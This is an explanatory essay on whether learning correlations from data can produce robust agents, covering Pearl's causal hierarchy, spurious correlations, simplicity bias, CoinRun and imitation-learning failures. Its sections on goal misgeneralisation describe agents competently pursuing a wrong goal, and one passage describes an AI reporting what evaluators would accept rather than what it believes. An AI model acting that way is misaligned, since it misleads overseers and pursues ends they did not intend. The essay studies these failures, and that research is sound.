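# Can learning correlations from data produce robust, general agents?

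## What does the claim say, and what would count against it?

Most machine-learning systems learn by fitting a model to statistical regularities in data. An image classifier adjusts its internal numbers until it labels most of its training photographs correctly, and a language model adjusts its own until it predicts the next word of a text well. Critics call this learning correlational because neither system starts with an account of what causes what. They argue that a system that has learned only correlations will fail when its environment changes, and will deal poorly with other agents, whose behaviour usually changes. Others reply that enough varied data, or training by trial and error, gives a system whatever causal knowledge it needs. The dispute is older than today's language models, and at least one of its main figures has changed his mind.

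### Environments, agents and causal models

A system learns from examples drawn from a probability distribution, called the training distribution, in which some kinds of example are more common than others. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* that if the system is later given new, independent examples from the same distribution, several standard algorithms, including neural networks, converge on the lowest achievable error as data accumulate. A distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the one the system meets in use. Good performance after a shift is called out-of-distribution generalisation, and statistical theory offers no such guarantee for it.

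An agent is a system that acts towards goals. Everitt, Hammond and colleagues, who study AI safety with causal models, use the term for anything that behaves as if it were trying to steer the world in a particular direction, including animals, organisations and machines. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. Acting depends more on knowing causes than predicting does. In an example from Schölkopf and colleagues, open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them doesn't stop the rain.

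A causal model gives the distribution of its variables both without interventions and under them, where an intervention is an outside change to a variable or to the mechanism that sets it. In the usual formal version, the structural causal model, every variable X gets its value from an equation X := f(parents of X, U). The parents are X's direct causes, and the noise term U stands for everything the model leaves out. To force X to the value x, written do(X = x), one replaces X's equation with X := x and leaves the other equations unchanged. A softer intervention changes the equation or the noise without fixing X to a value. A purely statistical model is a single joint distribution with no such equations to replace, and it describes the system only while no one intervenes.

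### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who did much to develop this formalism, sorts causal questions into three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018): association, intervention and counterfactuals. Association concerns P(y | x), the probability of y after one has seen x, as when a doctor uses a symptom to judge how likely a disease is. Intervention concerns P(y | do(x)), as when I ask whether my headache will go if I take aspirin. A counterfactual question asks how something that has already happened would have gone otherwise, as when I ask whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache. Pearl's rule is that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one.

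Take a machine with two lamps, X and Y, each on (1) or off (0). Someone glances at it at random moments for months and finds both lamps on 40 per cent of the time, both off 40 per cent, X alone on 10 per cent and Y alone on 10 per cent. More glances will only sharpen these four numbers. At least three different wirings produce exactly these frequencies:

| | X drives Y; a loose contact reverses the signal 20% of the time | X drives Y; but Y sticks on 20% of the time and off another 20% | Y drives X; a loose contact reverses the signal 20% of the time |
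|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing: X is on. Chance that Y is on | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Doing: someone forces X on. Chance that Y is on | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Imagining: both are on. Chance that Y would be on if X had been off | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

The top row is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8 for every wiring. The middle row separates the wirings in which X drives Y from the one in which Y drives X. If Y drives X, forcing X on disconnects it from Y, so Y is still lit half the time. The bottom row also separates the two wirings that give the same results for every intervention on X. With the loose contact, two lit lamps mean that the contact held at that moment, so Y would have been dark if X had been off. With the sticking lamp, Y is on in 80 of every 100 moments when X is on. In 20 of those 80 it was stuck on, so a quarter of the time it would have stayed lit if X had been off.

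If a hidden switch controlled both lamps, the four frequencies would again be the same, but forcing X would not change Y. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of storks, whose numbers predict human birth rates in Europe fairly well. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might affect both, and we cannot tell which from the two sets of figures without further assumptions. Pearl blames some of the confusion on the language of equations. He told Quanta Magazine in *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018) that algebra is symmetric, so if X tells us about Y, then Y tells us about X.

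In the lamp example, a naive observer at worst expects an effect where there is none. Correlation can also get the direction of an effect wrong. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) construct a population in which a quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug helps the resistant patients and harms the others. Doctors prescribe it mainly to people with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant people show. In the records, 74 per cent of treated patients survive, against 32 per cent of the untreated. Yet 25 per cent would survive if everyone were given the drug, and 40 per cent if no one were. The drug looks beneficial in the records because doctors gave it mainly to resistant patients. About 2 per cent of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug. This figure comes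 from the equations that define the example, since a trial cannot show what would have happened to the same patients under a different treatment.

Bareinboim and colleagues also prove that such gaps exist for almost every structural causal model, in a precise measure-theoretic sense. Data from one level do not settle the answers at higher levels, and no amount of computing or more of the same data closes the gap. Outside knowledge can help, since a researcher who knows part of the causal graph can sometimes work out the effect of an intervention from records alone. At least half of their chapter is about when this is possible.

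### The argument as premises

With these terms the critics' case comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. When an agent's environment changes, some causal mechanism behind its observations has changed, just as it would under an intervention.
2. The correlations of the old environment do not fix what happens under interventions.
3. Other agents act, learn and adapt, and so are a further source of change.
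4. Therefore correlational learning is not enough for a robust, general agent.

A new environment can be treated as an intervention even if nobody intervened. Schölkopf and colleagues view any real distribution as the product of causal mechanisms, so a change in the distribution must come from a change in at least one of them. This premise is nearly true by definition, and it implies little until one specifies which mechanisms change. They therefore add the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which states that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in a few mechanisms, while the rest stay the same. If so, an agent with a causal model needs to correct only a small part of it. But the hypothesis is an empirical assumption, and a poor one for an environment in which everything changes at once.

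When a system predicts labels from inputs, statisticians usually classify shifts by which part of the data distribution changes. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the relation between input and label stays the same. In label shift, the mix of labels changes, but the mix of inputs within each label stays the same. In concept shift, the relation itself changes, so the same input can have a different correct label than before.

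These categories depend on the direction of prediction, as an example from Schölkopf and colleagues shows. Altitude affects temperature at weather stations, and Austria and Switzerland have different mixes of altitudes but roughly the same physics. For a system that predicts temperature from altitude, moving from one country to the other is a covariate shift, and the learned rule should still roughly hold. For a system that predicts altitude from temperature, the same move is a label shift, and the learned rule goes wrong although no law of nature has changed. If the climate then warmed by two degrees, the first system's predictions would also be wrong, because of concept shift. The causal description is the same for both directions of prediction. The mechanism that sets altitudes differs between the two countries, and warming changes the mechanism that turns altitude into temperature.

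Mathematics supports the premise about correlations and interventions, but some papers state it much more strongly than others. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs families of systems with n variables in which a description of fixed length can be enough to answer every observational question, while the answers about interventions take a number of bits that grows in proportion to n². Going from 10 variables to 100 multiplies that number by about a hundred. The paper concludes only that training on observational prediction *need not* produce competence about interventions in the worst case. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls it "a mathematical impossibility" for a model that has only seen P(Y | X) to compute P(Y | do(X)) "without supplementary causal knowledge", whatever the amount of data or the size of the model.

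This is correct as a statement about what follows from a distribution, but a learner may still get the answer right. Someone who assumes that forcing lamp X on works just like seeing it lit will be right under two of the three wirings in the table. The qualification about supplementary knowledge also matters a good deal once the training data include medical textbooks.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists the actions and adaptations of other agents among the key sources of distribution shift, and criticizes single-agent research for tending to ignore them or treat them as part of the environment. One of its examples is a negotiating agent that can become catastrophically overconfident when the stakes are high because its training partners used tactics that were too similar. Unlike a physical environment such as a mountain road, a rival negotiator may also change tactics in response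 to what the agent has learned. But other agents can also help an agent learn. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Interaction* (2022) notes that an agent gets observational data by watching others and interventional data by acting itself, and that the two together can supply what it needs to learn causal structure.

Even granting all three premises, the conclusion needs two more steps. The first is that a robust agent needs answers to questions about interventions. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a version of this. The second is that correlational learning leaves a system with only correlations. This step is ambiguous because people use "correlational" to mean three different things.

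### Objective, data and representation

Sometimes the complaint is about the training objective: the system only learns to predict. Pearl's 2018 paper makes a sweeping version of this complaint, that a system stays at the level of association as long as it optimises some property of the observed data, "however noble or sophisticated". But a system can learn the effect of an intervention through prediction alone. Suppose an experimenter sets lamp X by tossing a coin, and a system learns to predict Y from the resulting records. The best possible predictor will then give 0.8 if X drives Y and 0.5 if it doesn't, which is exactly the effect of the intervention. So the general claim about objectives is false, which leaves only a claim about prediction from certain kinds of records. A narrower claim, that trial and error teaches something prediction cannot, can be tested by experiment. It would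 be refuted if a system that had only ever learned to predict did as well after the same shifts as one that had learned by acting, with comparable information available to both.

Another complaint is that the system learns from passive data, meaning records it did not produce by its own actions. Such data can still contain interventions, as when a system reads reports of clinical trials that others ran. Schölkopf and colleagues also describe a middle category, data in which interventions or shifts have occurred but the learner does not know where. Much of the data systems learn from in practice presumably belongs there. Pearl softened his position after ChatGPT appeared. When Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, asked whether AI programs were still stuck at the first level, Pearl answered that the restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text", and text may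 contain information from the higher levels.

The evidence that could refute a claim about passive data depends on how strong the claim is. If it covers only records without interventions and a learner without assumptions, the lamp table proves it and no experiment could overturn it. If the claim is that passive training cannot prepare a system to find out causes, a counterexample would be a system that trains only on other people's records and later works out a causal structure absent from those records. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports something close to this. Its agents learned by imitating an expert's experiments and could then use causal links that had been absent from training, provided they could run their own experiments at test time. The result therefore doesn't count against a narrower claim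 about systems that never act at all.

The remaining complaint is that the trained system contains no causal model, whatever its objective and data. Pearl still held this view in 2023. He had given ChatGPT a puzzle about a firing squad, in which a prisoner would have died even if one of two riflemen had held his fire, and after some prompting it produced an answer he graded A+. But he told Mackenzie that the program "doesn't have a causal model itself", and that one would have to start prompting from scratch with a problem of the same structure about inoculations. This was only an informal trial of one early chatbot, but it is a good form of test. If a system solves the firing squad puzzle and then fails on a different story with the same structure, that supports Pearl. Consistent success across such stories, on interventions that the training data do not describe, would count against him.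 It would also count against him if researchers found internal states in the network that stand for the variables, altered one of them, and saw the outputs change as the causal model predicts.

Some versions of the complaint allow no such evidence. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* holds that when a purely observational learner appears to reason causally, the ability must come from regularities in its training data and not from genuine causal understanding. If we explain every success this way in advance, no behaviour can be evidence either way, and the learner lacks "genuine" understanding by definition.

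The whole argument would fail, regardless of the three complaints, if someone found an agent that performs well across a wide range of shifts and demonstrably has no causal model. High accuracy on fresh samples from the training distribution is not evidence for either side, since both sides expect it.

### Who holds what

Although Pearl changed his mind about text, he reportedly still thinks that no amount of scaling will take language models to artificial general intelligence. This second-hand account comes from a social-media post of February 2026, reproduced in the blog entry *scaling wont get you to agi* (2026). His reported reason is that the models never receive the raw data hospitals collect on treatments, only what doctors have written about them. In the interview with Mackenzie, he put reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, at level "one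 and three-fourths". Such an agent learns from its own interventions, but in his view it cannot infer anything about a move it has never tried, or about two moves in combination.

*Towards Causal Representation Learning*, by Bernhard Schölkopf, Yoshua Bengio and others, agrees that statistical models are reliable only while conditions stay fixed. But it still relies on learning, and proposes training neural networks to discover the causal variables and mechanisms from data, with the help of weak general assumptions.

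Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, goes further. Marcus (2020) sees no hope of robust intelligence without first building systems with what he and Ernest Davis call deep understanding. In support, he cites Bengio, who wrote in 2019 that current methods "seem weak" when they must generalise beyond the training distribution.

Yann LeCun's objection is mainly about representation. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he says an intelligent system needs a world model, which takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the next state. He describes this as a causal model. He says a pure language model does not plan with such a model, and he rejects the view that the field already has the right paradigm and need only scale it up. But he accepts prediction as a way of learning, provided the system predicts abstract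 features rather than every pixel. He also grants that astronomers, who cannot intervene on planets, arrive at models that are "kind of causal".

Two camps with little in common take the other side. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued around 1990 that a robot does not need an internal model of the world, because it can check the world itself through its sensors. His robots ran on layers of simple behaviours that tied sensing directly to action. On this view, a robust agent does not need what the critics ask for. Richens and Everitt list some modern reasons for the same doubt before arguing against it: causal models are hard to learn, they seem more powerful than most tasks require, and the best systems have managed without explicit ones.

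Defenders of scaling can accept that an agent needs causal knowledge but deny that anyone has to build it in. Brodsky's *Beyond big models* associates the scaling view with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In *Racing for Cause* (Sandusky, 2024), the neuroscientist Konrad Kording gave a reason why scaling might work. Babies have a bias towards causal explanations and machines do not, he said, so researchers have to make up the difference with so much data that a machine has to learn what causes what to handle it. But he rated the chance of general AI within a decade at only two on a scale from one to ten. In the same article, Dhanya Sridhar, who works on causal inference at Mila, did not assume that future systems will be more robust. She thinks this depends on whether researchers come to understand the shortcuts that learning algorithms take, and can steer the algorithms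 towards patterns that stay the same across contexts.

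## Why do learned correlations fail when the environment changes?

Most correlational learning rests on one principle, empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the model with the lowest average training error. A designer picks a loss function ℓ, which measures how wrong a prediction is, and a family of models, such as every possible setting of one neural network. The training procedure then searches the family for the model f with the smallest average loss over the n training examples:

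(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

This expression does not include the reason an input x goes with its label y. Using a feature that helps predict the label lowers the average loss, whether the link comes from a law of nature or from how someone collected the data.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this failure with cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. It will then fail on a cow standing on a beach. The link between cows and grass is a spurious correlation, which holds in training but can break when the environment changes. Researchers call reliance on such links shortcut learning. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025)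 similarly distinguishes core features, which carry the meaning of the label, as an animal's shape does, from non-core features, which only tend to accompany it, as grass does.

The paper that presents the cow thought experiment also gives a small system of equations in which the failure can be calculated. X₁ is random noise, Y := X₁ + noise, and X₂ := Y + noise, so X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. The noise in X₁ and Y has a variance of 10 in one training set and 20 in another, and the noise in X₂ has a variance of 1 in both. If we pool the two sets in equal parts and predict Y from X₁ alone, the mean squared error is 15. The best linear predictor from both variables is X₁/16 + 15X₂/16, with an error of about 0.94. Minimising training error therefore puts nearly all the weight on X₂, the effect. This does no harm until someone sets X₂ to a million. Y does not change, because X₂ does not cause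 it, but the prediction jumps to about 940,000.

### Coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues also built an image dataset, Coloured MNIST, to produce this failure on purpose. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the task is to say whether a digit is low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). The researchers first flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that the shape of the digit agrees with the label only 75 per cent of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green. The colour agrees with the label 80 per cent of the time in one training set, 90 per cent in a second and only 10 per cent in the test set. A rule that looks only at colour and a rule that looks only at shape then have these accuracies:

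| | First training set | Second training set | Both training sets | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour rule | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |
| Shape rule | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The third column is a plain average because both training sets contain 30,000 images, according to *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020).

A rule that uses both colour and shape can be at most 85 per cent accurate on the pooled training data. When the two features indicate the same answer, the rule gives that answer, and when they disagree, it has to follow one of them. Colour is right and shape wrong for 0.85 × 0.25, or about 21 per cent, of the training images, while shape is right and colour wrong for 0.75 × 0.15, or about 11 per cent. The most accurate rule in training therefore always follows colour. In the test set, colour is right and shape wrong for 2.5 per cent of the images, while shape is right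 and colour wrong for 67.5 per cent.

Real networks behaved much as the table predicts. Over ten runs of empirical risk minimisation, Arjovsky and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 87.4 per cent in training and 17.1 per cent on the test set, where guessing would give 50. The training figure is above 85 per cent, so the networks must also have memorised some individual images. A network that saw only greyscale copies scored 73.5 per cent in training and 73.0 per cent on the test set. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the problem to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. In this version, the predictor with the lowest training error is wrong 90 per cent of the time once the colours flip.

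Training worked as intended here, since the networks found roughly the best rule for the distribution they had. The training data did contain evidence that colour was less reliable than shape, because colour agreed with the label more often in one training set than in the other, while shape agreed equally often in both. Averaging the loss over the pooled images discards this evidence. Training methods meant to remove spurious features try to use it. Arjovsky and colleagues add that standard practice often destroys such evidence before training starts. For example, the handwriting in MNIST came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of the dataset shuffled it until the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers.

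Coloured MNIST, however, was designed to make colour a better predictor than shape, whereas in real photographs an animal's shape usually identifies it better than the grass does. In the dialogue that ends their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues accept that minimising training error can find a stable rule that makes no errors, given data from many environments. But experiments on neural networks suggest that shortcuts can persist even where the stable feature predicts best.

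### A preference for simple features

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) studied simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple models. The researchers made images with a handwritten digit in one half and a photograph in the other. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to work out the label. Four standard types of network reached 100 per cent accuracy after training on 50,000 of these images. The researchers then swapped either the digit or the photograph in each image for a random one. Swapping the photographs made no difference to the networks' outputs, but swapping the digits scrambled them. The photographs were also good evidence, since a network given only photographs reached 95.4 per cent accuracy.

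The digit was still the slightly better predictor, so empirical risk minimisation alone could explain this result. A second experiment, on artificial data, rules out that explanation. One feature was simple, because a single cut separated most positive examples from most negative ones, but noise limited its accuracy to 95 per cent. Each of the other features arranged positive and negative examples in seven alternating bands, which take six cuts to separate but allow 100 per cent accuracy. Networks trained on the banded features alone scored 100 per cent on fresh examples. Networks of the same sizes that also had the noisy simple feature scored between 94.0 and 94.9 per cent, and randomising that feature reduced their accuracy to about 50 per cent. Adding a less predictive feature had therefore lowered accuracy even without a distribution shift. A search over learning rates and other training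 settings did not help.

The banded features give lower error over the whole distribution, but the networks did not use them. The networks still classified between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent of the training examples correctly, presumably by memorising the exceptions to the simple rule. When many models fit the training examples about equally well, gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that adjusts the network, determines which one is learned. Shah and colleagues prove that, in a network with one hidden layer, gradient descent soon puts a large weight on a simple feature, while the weights on a three-band feature hardly move from their starting values. A likely reason is that once the simple feature classifies an example comfortably, that example adds almost nothing to the loss, so training on it no longer leads the network to learn other features. If so, this part of the failure comes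 from how gradient descent searches for correlations, and another learning method might not share it.

These datasets are artificial. To extend the result to real shortcuts, Shah and colleagues hypothesise that spurious features are simple. This seems plausible for backgrounds and colours. Telling white swans from bears by colour takes a simpler rule than telling them apart by shape, but the colour rule fails on polar bears. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) repeated the test with digits and photographs in ten classes and again found that the network relied mainly on the digits, though it reports only a "potential presence" of the extreme form of the bias.

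### Agents that run past the coin

When a shortcut fails, a classifier gives wrong labels, while an agent may go on acting skilfully towards the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave what they describe as the first empirical demonstrations of this failure, called goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills after a distribution shift but earns little reward, because it acts as if it were pursuing a different goal. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent does nothing sensible.

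Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path through the environment: either a goal-seeker produced it by pursuing some reward function, or a fixed, unoptimised rule did. The agent misgeneralises its goal if its reward is low and the path is more probable under the first explanation. The researchers tested the definition on paths they had constructed in a small grid world. The probability of goal-seeking was 0.9999 for a path that led to the goal's old position, but only 0.07 for one that wandered at random because there was no memorised route to follow.

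In their main experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels of CoinRun, a simple platform game, for 200 million time steps. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test how well agents cope with levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. The training levels varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

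The score alone would have hidden much of this, because a character that keeps running right often hits the coin by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline that moved and jumped to the right at random. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

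Langosco and colleagues also looked into which wrong goal the agent had learned. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values. So the two parts of the agent had learned different substitutes for the coin.

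Even 200 million steps of trial and error, which many people expect to teach a system causes, could not teach this agent whether reaching the coin or reaching the end of the level earned the reward. The agent could move only its own character, not the coin, so no action available to it in training could separate the two.

Acting helps more when an agent can reach situations that distinguish between two explanations. Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, give the example of someone who hears a rooster before every sunrise. Moving out of earshot would settle whether the sun depends on the rooster. But random exploration may not be enough to find such situations. In another of their examples, an agent has to make the right choice about n times in a row to reach the informative state. A random policy does this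 roughly once in 2ⁿ attempts, or once in a million for n = 20.

### Was the training data too narrow?

Defenders of correlational learning can reply that these experiments only show the effect of narrow data. The CoinRun results support them, since the same algorithm learned to go for the coin once the training levels changed a little. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agents ran past the moved coin in tests much less often, and higher shares lowered the failure rate further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports another replication, in which spreading coins evenly over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

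The reply also applies to Coloured MNIST. Suppose we add images from the reversed environment until they make up a share q of the training data. The colour rule is then right for a fraction 0.85 − 0.75q of the images. Once q exceeds about 13 per cent, this falls below the shape rule's 75 per cent, and empirical risk minimisation favours shape.

How much variety an agent needs depends on the task. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level distinguishing if pursuing the wrong goal there can reduce reward. Suppose total reward on a level lies between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels is distinguishing. An agent with the wrong goal can get the best possible reward on all the other levels and lose at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible. If α ≤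 ε, training that stops within ε of the best average reward can therefore produce an agent with the wrong goal.

In experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a mouse in a maze learned to run to the corner where the cheese usually lay rather than to the cheese itself. Ordinary training corrected this only when about 10 per cent of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. In a game with keys and chests, about 10 per cent of levels also had to expose the wrong goal, while 1 per cent was enough in a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish. The researchers then let an adversary choose training levels by regret, which is how much worse an agent does than the best possible policy. This favours the rare levels on which the wrong goal fails. With exact regret values and the most flexible adversary, the agents learned the right goal in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 in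 the underlying mix distinguished it from the wrong one. But calculating exact values requires a program that can already solve the game. With estimated values, the same adversary did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests.

So CoinRun is poor evidence for a general limit on correlational learning. But the broad data used to train today's models may not have had the same effect as the relocated coins. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a model that answers questions about pictures, using images that lack an object but keep its usual surroundings. The model reported the missing object in 61.2 per cent of images that showed only the background, and in 64.8 per cent of those from which the researchers had painted out the object. Further training to remove such associations cut the error rate to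 between 12 and 23 per cent. The paper does not claim that the errors arise only because objects and backgrounds occur together in the training data.

*PragMatch* (2026) tests whether similar models can tell a deliberate clash between a picture and its text, such as an ironic one, from a mere mismatch. All but one of the models did better without the picture, which suggests that they relied mainly on cues in the text. When prompted to reason step by step, one of the models, InternVL2.5-8B, recognised 65.4 per cent of the deliberate clashes, but only 50.1 per cent after the researchers masked surface cues such as wording and style. Inserting misleading cues into the mismatches lowered its accuracy on them from 39.9 to 26.1 per cent. The model was poor at the task to begin with, so these results are weak evidence about stronger models. LLaVA-1.6-7B, the unlearning paper's baseline on another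 benchmark, is also a small open model. Both papers test models that take images, so they don't show how far a text-only language model of 2026 relies on spurious cues.

Still, these results count against the idea that large datasets alone remove shortcuts. *MVI-Bench* (2025), a test of how misleading images affect such models, notes that they train on up to billions of image-text pairs. At that scale, even a small proportion of misleading pairs can add up to a systematic bias. The paper also says that shortcuts remain hard to reduce when training supplies only the right answers and no reasons for them. A defender of learning from data can answer that even billions of pictures contain too little of the relevant variation, because people rarely photograph an object's usual surroundings without the object. That is a fair point, but it concedes part of the critics' case, because the amount of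 data then matters less than whether the data contains the right changes, and someone has to identify those changes.

How much a model relies on spurious correlations depends on its training method as well as its data. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* compared image models that were all trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In some classes, many images led several different models to rely strongly on non-core features, which suggests that the data contributed. But the training method also made a significant difference to how much a model relied on such features.

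Sometimes the training data do not determine the right answer for any learner. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Nothing in its training made this a mistake, and it could not have learned from a causal model of the maze whether its designers cared about colour or shape. The designers could have reduced the ambiguity by adding red lines to the training mazes.

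Sometimes nobody can supply the missing examples. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) describes an AI system that answers questions about the weather, including whether the sun was shining, which its developers cannot observe. One agent might report what it believes, and another might give whatever answer the evaluators would judge to be true. Both earn the same reward as long as the evaluators judge correctly. The paper proves that feedback-based training that depends only on behaviour cannot guarantee the honest agent, even with perfect feedback. It does not estimate how likely such training is to fail. The proof covers agents that act optimally under every distribution shift, and by Richens and Everitt's theorem such agents must have learned a causal model. An agent can therefore know what causes what in its environment and still pursue the wrong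 goal.

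## Can a system learn causes without acting?

The CoinRun agents could act, but none of their available actions could separate the coin from the end of the level. A system that learns only from records cannot act at all, so any knowledge it has of causes must come from the records or from assumptions about them. How much it can learn about causes this way is partly a mathematical question.

### What records can settle

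Bareinboim and colleagues' causal hierarchy theorem concerns the gaps between Pearl's levels. For almost every structural causal model, some other model produces exactly the same observational distribution but gives a different answer to at least one question about an intervention. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random has zero probability of being an exception. However, a complete account of a higher level determines the levels below it, because observation can be treated as an intervention on nothing, as in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021).

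*The Causal Description Gap* summarises the theorem as showing that *some* higher-level questions have no answer in lower-level data. Even for those questions, the data usually rule out some answers. In the earlier example, both lamps are on 40 per cent of the time, and X alone is on 10 per cent. Suppose someone forces X on permanently. This changes nothing in the 50 moments out of 100 when X would have been on anyway, so Y is on in 40 of those and off in 10. We can't tell from the records what Y would do in the other 50, so the chance that Y is on when X is forced on lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.9.

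More thinking does not narrow this range. *TRACE* (2026) states a proposition that if all the evidence is observational, no debate between AI agents can justify a tighter verdict than such bounds under the agents' declared assumptions, however long the debate runs or however many agents take part. The agents can still narrow the range by bringing in new evidence or agreeing on further assumptions.

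Inferring causes from correlations depends largely on two very general assumptions. The first, which the philosopher David Papineau calls Reichenbach's Principle, is that if two quantities correlate, either one causes the other or something else causes both. The second, the Faithfulness Condition, is roughly that causal links show up as correlations. Suppose the machine has a third lamp, Z, which correlates with Y but not with X. If Y drove X, whatever links Z to Y would also link Z to X, and by faithfulness Z and X would correlate. They don't, so Y does not drive X. If we also assume that no hidden switch controls both X and Y, we can conclude without touching the machine that X drives Y.

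The correlations often still fit several causal graphs, and the standard methods then return all of them. Assumptions about noise can sometimes identify a single graph. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) notes that a different source of randomness may make it possible to tell which variable is the cause from the same kind of data.

Varied environments help for a related reason. A second machine of the same make might stand in another room, where X is on 80 per cent of the time instead of 50. If X drives Y through the loose contact, Y still matches X 80 per cent of the time, but the chance that X is on, given that Y is on, rises from 0.8 to about 0.94 (0.64 / 0.68). The rule from X to Y is the same in both rooms and the rule from Y to X is different, as we would expect if X drives Y and only the frequency of X differs. If Y drove X, both the frequency of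 Y and the mechanism for X would have had to change in exactly the proportions that keep the rule from X to Y the same, which would be a strange coincidence under the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis.

As with Coloured MNIST, pooling the records removes this evidence. The rooms must also differ in the right way. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) sets out when a real action counts as an intervention on a treatment. Presumably, the action must change how often people get the treatment without changing how the outcome depends on it. If the second room also had a damp contact, the comparison would be misleading.

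### The brake light

Imitation is an obvious way to get an agent out of passive data. In behavioural cloning, its simplest form, a network learns to predict an expert's action from what the expert saw, and then takes the predicted action itself. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks cloned from the same driver. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard masked. Both reach a low training error, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the brake light is on.

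Braking when the brake indicator light is on is a good rule in the recordings, presumably because a driver who is braking in one frame is usually still braking in the next. A pedestrian causes the braking, and the braking turns on the light. Once the network is driving, the light depends on the network's own actions. It stays off until the network brakes, and the network doesn't brake until the light comes on. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the hazard on the road as a hidden confounder, a common cause of the braking and the indicator light.

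A sign of this problem is that extra information makes the agent worse. De Haan and colleagues tested this on five standard control tasks, including a simulated hopping robot and the video game Pong. Some imitators could see the expert's previous action, which in the video games appeared as a small symbol on the screen. Others saw the original images, or random noise in place of the previous action. The imitators that could see the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never did as well. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves on held-out recordings better than the others but scored lower when they played, so choosing an agent by its accuracy on those recordings would have picked the worse player.

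They also reproduce results by Wang and colleagues from a near-photorealistic driving game, where one imitator could see the car's past path and the other could not:

| | Error in predicting the expert (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions needed | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the past path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without it | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

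De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence that the problem is common in realistic settings. The collision figures vary widely enough to make that a slight overstatement, but the effect is in the same direction in every column.

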